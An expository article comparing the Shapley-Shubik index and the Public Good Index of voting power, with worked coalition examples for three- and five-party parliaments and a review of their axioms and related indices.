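# The Public Good Index and the Shapley-Shubik Index: How Two Measures of Voting Power Differ

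## Seats, winning coalitions and the idea of a power index

A power index is a formula that gives each member of a voting body a number measuring their influence over the result, based on the voting rule and the votes each member holds. The members may be parties in a parliament, states in the Council of the European Union or shareholders in a company. The American game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published one of the two best-known indices in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They warned that people who redesign a legislature can bias the distribution of power without intending to or noticing. In 1982 the economist Manfred Holler proposed a different formula, the Public Good Index (PGI). The Shapley-Shubik index is based on how often a party turns a growing coalition from losing to winning, while the PGI is based on how often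 a party belongs to a winning coalition that would stop winning if any member left. The two formulas can give very different answers for the same seats and majority rule.

A three-party parliament shows why such a formula is useful. Holler and Napel (2003), in *Local Monotonicity of Power*, start from parties with 45, 35 and 20 percent of the seats, where a simple majority decides. No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can, since even the two smallest together have 55 percent. Each party therefore needs one partner, and either of the others will do. All three have the same position under the voting rule, although the largest party has more than twice as many seats as the smallest.

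Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this observation to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that each state's representatives would vote as a bloc and that the large states would then dominate the House. In a 1788 pamphlet he argued that a bloc's power differs from its size, and made a rough attempt to measure it. He seems to have counted, for each state, the winning coalitions it belonged to that had no votes to spare, which makes his method closer to Holler's index than to any other. His complaint was mistaken, because by a standard modern measure the power of the thirteen blocs would have been almost exactly proportional to their size. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out a proper theory in 1946, but other scholars overlooked it, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much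 of it in the 1960s.

All these measures describe only the voting rule, ignoring what the parties want and which of them are natural allies. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, grants that such an a priori measure may help little in predicting a particular vote. It is useful for comparing the positions that a rule gives to different members, or for judging a change of rule before anyone knows which issues will come up.

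### Weighted games

Game theorists write a voting rule of this kind as [quota; weights] and call it a weighted game. The weights are the parties' votes, and the quota is the number of votes a decision requires. With 100 seats, the three-party parliament is [51; 45, 35, 20]. Any set of parties, even a single party, is a coalition, whether or not its members would ever govern together. A coalition wins if its weights add up to at least the quota and loses otherwise.

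If we number the parties by size, the winning coalitions in this parliament are {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. The three pairs are minimal winning coalitions, meaning that each loses if any one member leaves. The coalition of all three parties still wins if any one party leaves. For example, if party 3 leaves, parties 1 and 2 still have 80 seats. A member whose departure leaves a winning coalition still winning is a surplus member, so all three parties are surplus in this coalition. The test removes one party at a time, so every member can be surplus even though the coalition would lose if two left together.

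A party has a swing in a winning coalition, or is critical to it, if the coalition would lose without that party. Party 3 has a swing in {1,3} and in {2,3}, but it is surplus in {1,2,3} because {1,2} wins without it. Whether a party is critical or surplus therefore depends on the coalition.

Researchers call a party a dummy if it is not critical to any winning coalition. Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, give the example of a legislature with parties of 6, 5, 5 and 1 seats, where nine votes make a majority. Any two of the three larger parties have a majority together, and none of them can reach one with only the one-seat party's help, so no majority ever depends on the one-seat party. Among the parliaments without a majority party in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001, Ansolabehere and colleagues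 found a cluster of dummies, some of which held as much as 10 percent of the seats.

The textbook case is Luxembourg in the Council of the European Economic Community. The table of votes in CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council* (2016) gives France, Germany and Italy four votes each from 1958, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of these 17 votes. Since the other five states all held even numbers of votes, any group of them had an even total: 10, say, or 12, but never 11. Luxembourg's vote could have tipped the result only at 11. (On other matters the treaty also required the agreement of at least four states, and there Luxembourg could be the fourth.)

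### Different weights, the same game

Very different weights can describe the same three-party parliament. In *Which Criteria Qualify Power Indices for Applications?*, Kurz takes a committee with weights of 47, 36 and 17 percent and observes that weights of 2, 49 and 49, or of 40, 15 and 45, would describe it equally well, because in every case any two members win and no member wins alone. The first member can do exactly as much with 2 percent as with 47. Kurz concludes that a measure of power should depend on the game itself, meaning the list of coalitions that win, and not on the particular weights used to describe it.

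Napel reduces the same kind of committee to [2; 1, 1, 1], which uses the smallest possible whole numbers. Political scientists call these minimum integer weights. Under this convention a dummy has weight zero, so the 6-5-5-1 legislature becomes [2; 1, 1, 1, 0].

Two parliaments with different seat splits can be the same game, which is easy to miss. Ansolabehere and colleagues present splits of 4-3-1-1 and 4-2-2-1 as separate cases with separate minimum weights. In both, five seats make a majority, the party with four seats can reach it with any one partner, and the other three parties can reach it without that party only if all three join together. The winning coalitions are identical, and [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] describes both parliaments. There are thus far fewer distinct situations after an election than possible results, and Laver and Benoit (2015), in *The basic arithmetic of legislative decisions*,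 use this fact to classify party systems into five types. Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu, in *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, remark that real legislatures almost never contain just three parties once one counts the small ones.

Another reason to start from coalitions is that some voting rules cannot be described by weights. Kurz imagines two parents and two children choosing a weekend trip, where a plan passes if at least one parent and at least one child agree. The mother and daughter can pass a plan, as can the father and son, but the two parents alone cannot, and neither can the two children. If each person had a weight, the two winning pairs would together weigh at least twice the quota, and the two losing pairs would together weigh less than twice the quota. But both totals count the same four people, so no such weights exist. Legislatures with two chambers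 can have the same structure. An index that needs only the list of winning coalitions still works for these rules.

The list can be shortened further to the minimal winning coalitions. As Freixas and Kurz (2014) note in *The Cost of Getting Local Monotonicity*, these are enough to fix the whole game, because a coalition wins exactly when it contains one of them. People who accept this can still disagree about whether a party draws power from being critical in a larger coalition, one with a surplus member. The Shapley-Shubik index gives credit for such cases, while the PGI does not.

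A third measure, the normalised Banzhaf index, is useful for comparison. A party's index is its number of swings divided by the total number of swings for all parties. Swings count equally whether they occur in minimal winning coalitions or in coalitions with surplus members.

In [51; 45, 35, 20] each party has two of the six swings, so each scores one third. Banzhaf himself used the raw count of swings, and according to Felsenthal and Machover his followers introduced dividing by the total. They caution against reading too much into the resulting score, since it is only a party's share of a total that changes with the rule. The first voter's share of swings falls from one third under [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] to one quarter under [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. But if the other voters decide by tossing coins, its chance of being critical rises from one in four to three in eight. The Shapley-Shubik index and the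 PGI also add up to one across all parties, so they too can only be used to compare parties under a given rule.

### A parliament with five parties

With three equal positions there is nothing for two indices to disagree about. Holler and Napel use a parliament of five parties, which Napel takes up again in his later survey:

[51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]

Party 1 has 35 of 100 seats, party 2 has 20, and parties 3, 4 and 5 have 15 each. To win, a coalition that includes party 1 needs at least 16 seats from other parties. Party 2 has enough, so {1,2} wins with 55 seats, and it is minimal because it loses its majority if either member leaves. Without party 2, party 1 needs two of the 15-seat parties, because one would bring the total only to 50, one seat short of a majority. This gives three more minimal winning coalitions that include party 1, namely {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {1,4,5}, each with 65 seats.

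The four parties other than party 1 have 65 seats between them. They would have 45 without party 2 and 50 without one of the small parties, so they win only if all four unite. This gives the fifth and last minimal winning coalition, {2,3,4,5}.

Eight more coalitions win with at least one surplus member, which makes thirteen winning coalitions in all:

| Winning coalitions | Seats | Critical members | Surplus members |
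|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 55 | 1 and 2 | none |
| {1,3,4}, {1,3,5}, {1,4,5} | 65 | all three | none |
| {2,3,4,5} | 65 | all four | none |
| {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,5} | 70 | 1 and 2 | the 15-seat party |
| {1,3,4,5} | 80 | 1 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,3,5}, {1,2,4,5} | 85 | 1 | 2 and both 15-seat parties |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | 100 | none | all five |

The column of critical members shows 11 swings for party 1, 5 for party 2, and 3 each for parties 3, 4 and 5. The total is 25, so the normalised Banzhaf index gives them 44, 20, 12, 12 and 12 percent. These percentages keep the parties in order of size and are fairly close to their seat shares, though the largest party's percentage is higher than its seat share.

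A coalition in this example needs 51 seats to win, so parliament can deadlock. If party 1 and one small party vote against the remaining three parties, each side has 50 seats and neither can pass anything. If 50 seats were enough, party 1 could win with any one partner, and the list of minimal winning coalitions would be different.

The Shapley-Shubik index and the PGI can both be calculated by hand from these thirteen coalitions. Party 1 has 45 percent of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index but about 27 percent on the PGI. Party 2 ranks second on the Shapley-Shubik index but last on the PGI, behind three parties that each have fewer seats. Both indices have serious defenders. Which of them, if either, describes what these five parties could get from one another in a real legislature?

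## How the Shapley-Shubik index counts pivotal parties

A party's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings of the parties in which that party is pivotal. In each ordering, the parties join a coalition supporting a bill one at a time, and the pivotal party is the one whose seats first bring the coalition's total to or above the quota. For n parties, there are n! (n factorial) orderings, or n × (n − 1) × ... × 1.

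The three-party parliament [51; 45, 35, 20] has 3! = 6 orderings. Since each party needs exactly one partner to reach the quota, whichever party comes second is pivotal. Each party comes second in two of the six orderings, so its Shapley-Shubik index is one third.

The five-party parliament [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] has 120 orderings. In the order 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, the running total of seats is 15, 35, 70, so party 1 is pivotal. In the order 4, 5, 2, 3, 1, it is 15, 30, 50, 65. The coalition is still one seat short of the quota after party 2 joins, so party 3 is pivotal.

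There is no need to write out all 120, because party 1 takes each of the five places in exactly 24 of them:

- In first place it has only 35 seats, so it is never pivotal.
- In second place it is pivotal only if party 2 came before it. That happens in a quarter of the 24 orderings, which makes 6.
- In third place it is always pivotal, because any two other parties have 30 or 35 seats, and party 1 takes them past 51. This adds 24.
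- In fourth place it is again always pivotal, because any three other parties have 45 or 50 seats. This adds another 24.
- In last place it comes too late, since the other four already have 65 seats.

Party 1 is pivotal in 54 orderings. Party 2 is pivotal in second place when party 1 comes first (6 orderings). It is pivotal in third place when party 1 and one small party, with 50 seats between them, come before it. This covers three of the six possible pairs, or 12 orderings. It is pivotal in fourth place only when all three small parties come before it (6 orderings), because any three parties that include party 1 have already won. Party 2 is therefore pivotal in 24 orderings, and the remaining 42 are split equally among the three 15-seat parties, 14 each. The index is (54, 24, 14, 14, 14)/120, or 45 percent for party 1, 20 percent for party 2 and 11.7 percent for each small party.

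### The weight on each swing

Several orderings can produce the same swing. Party 1 has a swing when it joins parties 2 and 3, for instance. Those two can arrive in two different orders, and parties 4 and 5 can follow in two different orders, so this one swing accounts for four orderings. In general, if s parties are already in the coalition, they can line up in s! ways, and the n − s − 1 parties still to come can line up in (n − s − 1)! ways. Each swing therefore adds

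s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

to a party's index, and the index is the sum of these amounts over all the party's swings. This gives the same result as listing the orderings, with much less work. As Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, point out, one has to check only 2^(n−1) coalitions for each party. With 20 parties that is about half a million coalitions, against more than two quintillion orderings.

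For the five-party parliament the calculation looks like this:

| Parties already in the coalition (s) | Orderings per swing | Swings of party 1 | Swings of party 2 | Swings of each 15-seat party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pivotal orderings in total | | 54 | 24 | 14 |

A swing counts most in the smallest and largest coalitions, where its weight is 24/120, or one fifth. In a three-party coalition, its weight is only 4/120, or one thirtieth. Napel concedes that this may look curious to anyone thinking only of coalitions. The pattern follows from giving every ordering of the parties the same weight. A party is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or last, so each coalition size gets a total weight of one fifth. Only one set of four parties can precede the last party,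 so that one case gets the whole fifth. Six pairs can precede the party in third place, so each case gets only a sixth of that, or one thirtieth.

The normalised Banzhaf index, which weights all swings equally, gives almost the same scores here (44, 20 and 12 percent) because no party has a swing at either end of the table. The gap is wider where a member has a veto. Kurz (2018), in *The Power of the Largest Player*, describes a community association whose four owners hold 50, 26, 15 and 9 percent and decide by a two-thirds majority. Nothing passes without the largest owner, who therefore has a swing even after the other three have agreed. That swing is worth 1/4, and the owner's four other swings are worth 1/12 each. The owner therefore scores 7/12, or 58 percent, compared with 50 percent on the normalised Banzhaf index. Kurz also proves that in a body of n members, a member without complete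 control can score as much as (n − 1)/n. With five parties this is 80 percent, and a party reaches this score if it can win alone but the other four can also win by uniting.

Large members do not always gain, though. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* also covers companies with two equally large shareholders and many small ones, where the small shareholders have more power per share.

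Much of party 1's score comes from coalitions with surplus members. In the order 3, 2, 1, for instance, party 1 gets full credit even though parties 1 and 2 would win without party 3. Coalitions with surplus members account for 36 of party 1's 54 pivotal orderings and 12 of party 2's 24, but none of each small party's 14.

### What the queue stands for

The story of parties lining up to vote comes from the 1954 article itself. In a passage that the mathematician Philip Straffin reproduces in *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988), Shapley and Shubik imagine a group of people who are all willing to vote for a bill and do so in random order. They add that real balloting will probably be quite different, and suggest that it is better to think of the order as showing degrees of support, with the most enthusiastic members first. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in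 *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, note that the article also calls the whole arrangement "just a convenient conceptual device". Shapley and Shubik offered the queue as a way to calculate the index, not as an account of how parties negotiate.

Taken literally, the idea that members vote in a random order would be a poor account of voting, for reasons Haimanko (2025) lists in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*. Votes may be secret or simultaneous, in which case nobody is pivotal in this sense. Some members may never agree to the bill. And if members can watch one another vote, each has a motive to wait until its own vote would be decisive, so the order would not be random.

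In Napel's more political reading of the degrees of enthusiasm, the pivotal party is the least enthusiastic of those whose votes the bill needs, so the others most have to win it over with concessions on details that are still open. In a similar account, the parties' favourite policies lie on a line from left to right. If a simple majority decides and ties are impossible, the only policy that no other can defeat is the one favoured by the party in the middle when seats are counted from left to right. A party's index is its chance of being that middle party, provided that the parties' positions are drawn independently from the same distribution. Real parties hold fairly stable positions, so this assumption suits only an a priori measure.

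Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that the index assumes every party in the queue votes yes. Kurz and Napel answer this objection by letting each party vote yes or no when its turn comes, and they call a party pivotal if the result was open before its vote and settled after it. In the three-party parliament, the third party now decides if the first two disagree. They prove that a party's chance of being pivotal still equals its Shapley-Shubik index if and only if the probability of a particular split may depend on how many parties vote yes, but not on which ones. This condition allows parties to influence one another's votes, but it excludes pairs of allies who vote together more often than other pairs do, and most parliaments have such allies.

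### A shared inclination to say yes

Straffin derived the index without using a queue. In his model, p is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Every party then votes yes with probability p, independently of the others. A higher p might represent a more popular bill. A party's Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that its vote decides the result.

In the three-party parliament, a party is decisive when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The average over all values of p is 1/3, which equals the party's Shapley-Shubik index. If each party decided its vote by a fair coin toss instead, the probability would be 1/2, which is the party's Banzhaf measure before normalization.

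The model gives another explanation for the heavy weights at the extremes. The probability that a particular set of s parties votes yes while the other n − s − 1 vote no, averaged over p, is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. When p is close to 0 or 1, nearly all the parties vote the same way, so lopsided votes are more common than they would be if each party tossed a coin.

The model yields the Shapley-Shubik index only if the parties share the same p. Napel notes that if each party draws its own p separately, the model yields the Banzhaf measure instead. Leech, in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, shows that the Shapley-Shubik index requires stronger conditions on the voting probabilities than the Banzhaf index does. Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, objects that Straffin's voters behave like clones. He accepts that the model yields the index, but only as a measure of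 influence over the outcome among voters whose views are known to be highly correlated. A measure meant to assume nothing about the parties' preferences should not need that assumption. The model also contains no prize or bargaining, so it cannot show what a party would gain from coalition talks.

Machover and Felsenthal distinguish I-power, which is influence over whether a bill passes, from P-power, which is a party's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. They take the Shapley-Shubik index to be a measure of P-power. Such a measure ought to follow from a convincing model of how the parties bargain over the prize, but Machover argues that no such model exists for more than two voters. Some bargaining models have expected payoffs equal to the index, but Napel finds them less natural than those behind the nucleolus, another method of dividing a prize. In one of them, the voting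 rule affects only who makes the next proposal, and a proposal passes only if every party accepts it. In Machover's view, this leaves only the postulates that Shapley wrote down in 1953 to justify the index, and he calls that justification "rather vulnerable".

### The axioms

In a cooperative game, every group of players can earn some amount by working together. Shapley's postulates concern how much each player should get if all of them cooperate. Shapley's answer, now called the Shapley value, is the player's average contribution when the players join in random order. A voting rule is the special case in which a winning coalition earns 1 and a losing coalition earns 0. In each order, only the pivotal player then contributes anything, so the Shapley value is the Shapley-Shubik index.

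Shapley proved that his value is the only one with four properties: the players' shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and when two games are added together, so are the shares. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Shapley and Shubik were wrong to claim in 1954 that, as a result, any other way of assigning power in a committee would lead to logical inconsistency. The proof relies on adding games together, but the sum of two voting games is not a voting game, since a coalition that wins in both would be worth 2 instead of 1. On voting games alone, the four properties do not rule out other indices.

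The game theorist Pradeep Dubey solved this problem in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) by replacing addition with an axiom called transfer. As Abe (2026) explains in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, the axiom requires that if the same winning coalitions are added to two different rules, each party's power changes by the same amount under both.

An example with three parties illustrates the transfer axiom. If only all three together can win, each scores 1/3. If parties 1 and 3 can also win without party 2, party 2 becomes a dummy and the scores are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Adding this coalition lowers party 2's score by 1/3 and raises the other two scores by 1/6 each. Now suppose instead that parties 1 and 2 can win together and party 3 is a dummy, so the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If parties 1 and 3 can then also win together, transfer requires the same changes, which gives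 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Counting orderings gives the same result, because party 1 is now pivotal in four of the six. Dubey's proof works this way for every voting rule. The other three axioms fix the scores when there is only one minimal winning coalition, and transfer extends them to all other rules.

Later work has tried to derive the index from weaker or more natural assumptions. In *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001), Laruelle and Valenciano proposed a clearer statement of transfer and a weaker substitute for it. Abe shows that transfer is needed only for rules without a veto player if the index also treats the power to block a bill like the power to pass one. Haimanko replaces the requirement that the scores add up to one with a property about inactive parties. If no party has a veto, a party's Shapley-Shubik score equals the average of its scores after each party in turn,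 itself included, becomes inactive. In the three-party parliament, the average is (0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 1/3. The Banzhaf measure lacks this property, since a party starts with 1/2 and the average is again 1/3. Haimanko proves that the Shapley-Shubik index is the only index that satisfies this property, even if it holds only for some rules, together with transfer and an axiom that gives dummies 0 and a dictator 1.

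The PGI satisfies all of Dubey's axioms except transfer. In the last rule of the example, the minimal winning coalitions are {1,2} and {1,3}. Party 1 has two of the four memberships, so it scores 1/2, the same as before parties 1 and 3 could win together. But adding the same coalition to the first rule raised its score from 1/3 to 1/2. Felsenthal and Machover, who reject the PGI on other grounds, give this little weight as an objection to an index because they find transfer "by no means compelling" as a requirement for measuring voting power.

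## How the Public Good Index counts minimal winning coalitions

A party's Public Good Index (PGI) is its share of all the parties' memberships in minimal winning coalitions. To find it, one lists the minimal winning coalitions, counts each party's memberships, and divides each count by the total for all parties. If mᵢ is the number of minimal winning coalitions that include party i, the formula is

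PGI of party i = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + ... + mₙ)

The five-party parliament [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] has five minimal winning coalitions: {1,2}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5}, {1,4,5} and {2,3,4,5}. Party 1 belongs to four of them, party 2 to two, and each 15-seat party to three. The counts add up to 15, so the index is (4, 2, 3, 3, 3)/15, or 26.7 percent for party 1, 13.3 percent for party 2 and 20 percent for each 15-seat party.

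In *The Story of the Poor Public Good Index* (2019), Holler recalls that he first applied the measure in 1978 while studying Finland's parliament, and that he doubted it because it gave some larger parties lower scores than smaller ones. He added the public good interpretation later.

The case for leaving out coalitions with surplus members draws on the political scientist William Riker, who argued in 1962 that parties form coalitions no larger than they need to win. Haradau and Napel (2007), in *The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index*, summarise Holler's version of the argument, which is that if joining a coalition has a downside, parties will deliberately form only those that need every member to win. Holler accepts that larger coalitions occur, but attributes them to luck, similar preferences or tradition rather than power.

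Dividing by 15 only makes the scores add up to one. Holler stresses that it is not a rule for sharing. Each membership counts as one full point, whatever the coalition's size, because he thinks of the prize as a policy that all members enjoy in full. A coalition of four therefore adds four points to the total, twice as many as a coalition of two.

Drawing one of the five coalitions at random leads to the same scores. Party 1 has an 80 percent chance of being in it, party 2 has a 40 percent chance, and each small party has a 60 percent chance. Across all parties, these chances add up to 300 percent because the coalitions have three members on average, so dividing each chance by three gives the PGI.

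### The Deegan-Packel index

John Deegan and Edward Packel published a similar index in 1978, the year of Holler's Finnish study, and Holler is certain that neither side knew of the other's work. The Deegan-Packel index uses the same list of minimal winning coalitions but splits one unit of power equally among the members of each, so a party gets 1/2 from a coalition of two and 1/3 from a coalition of three. It treats all these coalitions as equally likely, so a party's index is the sum of its fractions divided by the number of minimal winning coalitions.

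In the five-party parliament the calculation is:

- Party 1: (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/5 = 0.30
- Party 2: (1/2 + 1/4)/5 = 0.15
- Each 15-seat party: (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4)/5 = 0.183

Party 2 still comes last, but the gap is smaller than on the PGI because one of its two coalitions has only two members, so each gets a half.

*Lexicographic Ranking based on Minimal Winning Coalitions* (Aleandri, Fragnelli and Moretti, 2022) gives an example in which two players have the same PGI but different Deegan-Packel scores. The minimal winning coalitions are {1,2}, {1,3}, {3,4}, {2,4,5} and {1,4,5}. Players 3 and 5 each belong to two of them, so both have a PGI of 2/12. The Deegan-Packel index gives player 3 a higher score, 6/30 against 4/30, because player 3's coalitions have two members each and player 5's have three. Player 3 is also the more useful partner, since it can replace player 5 in any winning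 coalition and the coalition will still win.

### The axioms of Holler and Packel

Some authors call the PGI the Holler-Packel index because Holler and Packel worked together on its theory. In 1983 they proved that it is the only index with four properties, which Safokem (2023) restates in *On Axioms and Validity Domains in Game Theory*. Three of them resemble Shapley's axioms: dummies get nothing, the scores add up to one, and renaming the parties does not change what each position is worth. The Deegan-Packel index also has these three, but only the PGI combines them with the fourth, which concerns merging two voting rules.

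The axiom applies to two rules for the same parties when no minimal winning coalition of one rule contains or equals a minimal winning coalition of the other. In the merged rule, a coalition wins if it wins under either original rule. Every minimal winning coalition remains minimal, so the merged rule's list combines the two original lists. The axiom requires each party's score under the merged rule to be a weighted average of its two original scores, with each rule weighted by its total number of memberships in minimal winning coalitions.

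In the five-party parliament, for example, suppose the minimal winning coalitions of the first rule are {1,2} and {2,3,4,5}, and those of the second are {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {1,4,5}. The first rule has 6 memberships and the second has 9, so their weights are 6/15 and 9/15. Party 1 scores 1/6 under the first rule and 3/9 under the second. Its merged score is (6/15 × 1/6) + (9/15 × 3/9) = 4/15, which is its PGI in the full parliament. Party 2 scores 2/6 under the first rule and is a dummy under the second, so its merged score is 2/15.

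The uniqueness proof breaks any voting rule into pieces that have one minimal winning coalition each. If that coalition has s members, the first three axioms require that each member get 1/s and everyone else get nothing. The piece has s memberships, so its weight is proportional to s. Multiplying 1/s by s gives each member one point, and adding up the points across all the pieces gives the PGI.

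The Deegan-Packel index satisfies a similar axiom in which each rule's weight is its number of minimal winning coalitions. Each minimal winning coalition then has the same weight, and each of its s members gets a share of 1/s. Choosing between this index and the Public Good Index therefore means deciding whether a coalition of four should count twice as much as a coalition of two.

The merging axiom is a weak reason for choosing the PGI. In Kurz's opinion, most axiomatisations of power indices contain one axiom that is less convincing than the others and looks made for the purpose. The merging axiom fits this description because the weights it prescribes are the denominators of the PGI formula. Someone who doubts that memberships are the right thing to count has no reason to accept it.

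Napel (1998), in *The Holler-Packel Axiomatization of the Public Good Index Completed*, closed a gap in the 1983 result by showing that none of the four axioms follows from the other three. One can check this by finding, for each axiom, an index that breaks only that one:

- An index that gives all parties the same score, dummies included, breaks only the axiom about dummies.
- Twice the PGI breaks only the requirement that the scores add up to one.
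- If the lowest-numbered member of each coalition takes all of that coalition's points, only the axiom about renaming fails.
- The Deegan-Packel index breaks only the merging axiom.

Later authors replaced the merging axiom. Safokem's thesis does so by comparing parliaments with different sets of parties, and one of its axioms, supplementation consistency, shows a practical difference between the two indices. Suppose a sixth party joins the five-party parliament and {1,2} now needs its support to win, while the other four minimal winning coalitions stay the same. The axiom requires the scores of the five original parties to shrink in the same proportion. Their PGI scores do, because their counts are still 4, 2, 3, 3 and 3, while the total rises from 15 to 16.

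Under the Deegan-Packel index, the newcomer's share comes only from its coalition partners. Parties 1 and 2 now get a third each from their joint coalition instead of a half, so party 1 falls from 0.30 to 0.267 and party 2 from 0.15 to 0.117. The three 15-seat parties keep their 0.183, as they should when a prize is divided, since parties outside the coalition never had a claim on it. On the PGI, the 15-seat parties' scores drop from 20 to 18.75 percent although none of their coalitions has changed. The drop is only an effect of scaling, so changes in a party's PGI need to be read alongside the raw counts.

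Safokem proves that the PGI is the only index that satisfies supplementation consistency, has scores that add up to one, and gives a merged party the sum of its founders' scores. The merger condition applies only when the founders share no minimal winning coalition and their merger removes no coalition from the list. The Deegan-Packel index also meets the merger condition, so supplementation consistency again distinguishes the two indices.

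### One number for the whole parliament

Haradau and Napel analyze the raw count, before any division, using the potential, a concept that game theorists borrowed from physics. A potential assigns a single number to a whole game so that each player's value equals the amount by which the number falls when that player is removed. The Banzhaf measure has a potential, but the nucleolus does not. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in the late 1980s that the Shapley value is the only value that has a potential and also divides among the players exactly what they can all earn together.

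Haradau and Napel prove that the potential for the raw PGI count is the number of minimal winning coalitions. The five-party parliament has 5. Removing party 1, with the quota still at 51, leaves only {2,3,4,5}, so the number falls by 4. Removing party 2 leaves {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {1,4,5}, so the number falls by 2. Removing party 3 leaves {1,2} and {1,4,5}, so the number falls by 3. Each decrease equals the number of minimal winning coalitions that the removed party belonged to.

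Two further properties follow from having a potential. The first is that any two parties affect each other's counts equally. If party 2 leaves, party 1's count falls from 4 to 3, and if party 1 leaves, party 2's count falls from 2 to 1, because either departure removes the one coalition they share. The second is that buying the parties out of parliament one at a time, paying each its count at the time it leaves, costs the same total in any order, which here is 5. If party 1 leaves first, it costs 4, party 2 then costs 1, and the rest cost nothing. In the opposite order, party 5 costs 3, party 4 costs 1, party 3 costs nothing, party 2 costs 1 and party 1 costs nothing.

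The PGI, whose scores add up to one, has no potential, because by Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem it would then have to equal the Shapley-Shubik index. Haradau and Napel similarly prove that the raw count is the only measure that has a potential and whose scores add up to the total number of memberships, which is 15 in the example. On this view, the Shapley-Shubik index distributes a total of one unit for winning, while the raw count distributes one unit to each member of every minimal winning coalition. Haradau and Napel interpret the potential as the number of opportunities the parties have to reach decisions together, and a party's count as the number of opportunities it adds.

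The two indices also differ in when coalition probabilities can be set. A party's Shapley-Shubik index is its chance of being critical when each coalition's probability depends only on its size and the total number of parties. The raw PGI count gives equal probabilities to the minimal winning coalitions, which can be identified only once the voting rule is known. Haradau and Napel show that no probabilities fixed before then would make the count an expected contribution, as the Shapley-Shubik index is.

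### Does the index extend beyond voting?

The Shapley value extends the Shapley-Shubik index to all cooperative games, in which a coalition can earn any amount. In 2018 Kurz described having such an extension as an advantage for an index, and wrote that the PGI had none. But Haradau and Napel had discussed one in 2007 under the name Holler-Packel value, and they credit it to a 1995 article by Holler and Xiaoguang Li.

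The extension replaces minimal winning coalitions with what Haradau and Napel call minimal crucial coalitions, which would earn less if any one member left. A player's value is the sum of the earnings of all the minimal crucial coalitions it belongs to. In a voting game each of these coalitions earns 1, so the value is the raw PGI count. Bertini and Stach (2015), in *On Public Values and Power Indices*, give Holler and Li's own condition that the coalition must earn more than every smaller coalition inside it. The two conditions agree if extra members never reduce what a coalition earns.

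Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 6 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 4, all three can earn 8, and every other coalition earns nothing. The coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} are minimal crucial coalitions. Player 1's value is 6 + 4 + 8 = 18, player 2's is 14 and player 3's is 12. These add up to 44, although the three players can earn only 8. The Shapley values are 4⅓, 2⅓ and 1⅓, which add up to 8.

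The Holler-Packel value therefore extends the raw count, but it does not tell the players how to divide their earnings. That cannot have been Kurz's objection, because he accepted that the Banzhaf measure has an extension, and that extension does not divide the earnings exactly either. His 2018 remark was a mistake. His later paper, *The Public Good index for games with several levels of approval* (Kurz 2021), instead credits Holler and Li with the generalisation.

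### Counting other coalitions

Kurz's 2018 comment places the PGI in a family of indices that differ in which coalitions they count and in whether the members split the credit. He thinks that removing the PGI would leave a gap in the family. The table shows some of its members for the five-party parliament, in percent:

| Index | What counts | Credit | Party 1 | Party 2 | Each 15-seat party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
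| Public Help | All winning coalitions | One point per member | 26.7 | 20 | 17.8 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | All winning coalitions | One point per critical member | 44 | 20 | 12 |
| PGI | Minimal winning coalitions | One point per member | 26.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Deegan-Packel | Minimal winning coalitions | One point split equally | 30 | 15 | 18.3 |
| Felsenthal | Winning coalitions of the smallest size | One point split equally | 50 | 50 | 0 |

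Bertini, Gambarelli and Stach proposed the Public Help index in 2008 as a modification of the PGI. It ranks party 2 above the small parties, but it also gives dummies a positive score, because a dummy belongs to many coalitions that would win without it. In an example by Bertini and Stach, the only minimal winning coalitions are {1,2} and {1,3}, and the fourth player, a dummy, scores 3/17.

Other variants count fewer coalitions. The Shift index counts only shift-minimal coalitions, which are minimal winning coalitions that would lose if a weaker party replaced any one member. All five coalitions in the five-party parliament meet this condition, so its scores there equal the PGI. The scores differ in a parliament with parties of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 seats, where six of the ten seats are needed to win. The largest party wins with any two of the middle parties, but the coalition would still win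 if the one-seat party replaced one of those two. The Shift index therefore does not count three of the seven minimal winning coalitions. This favours the smallest party even more than the PGI does, raising its score from 14.3 to 25 percent, while the largest party's score falls from 28.6 to 25 percent.

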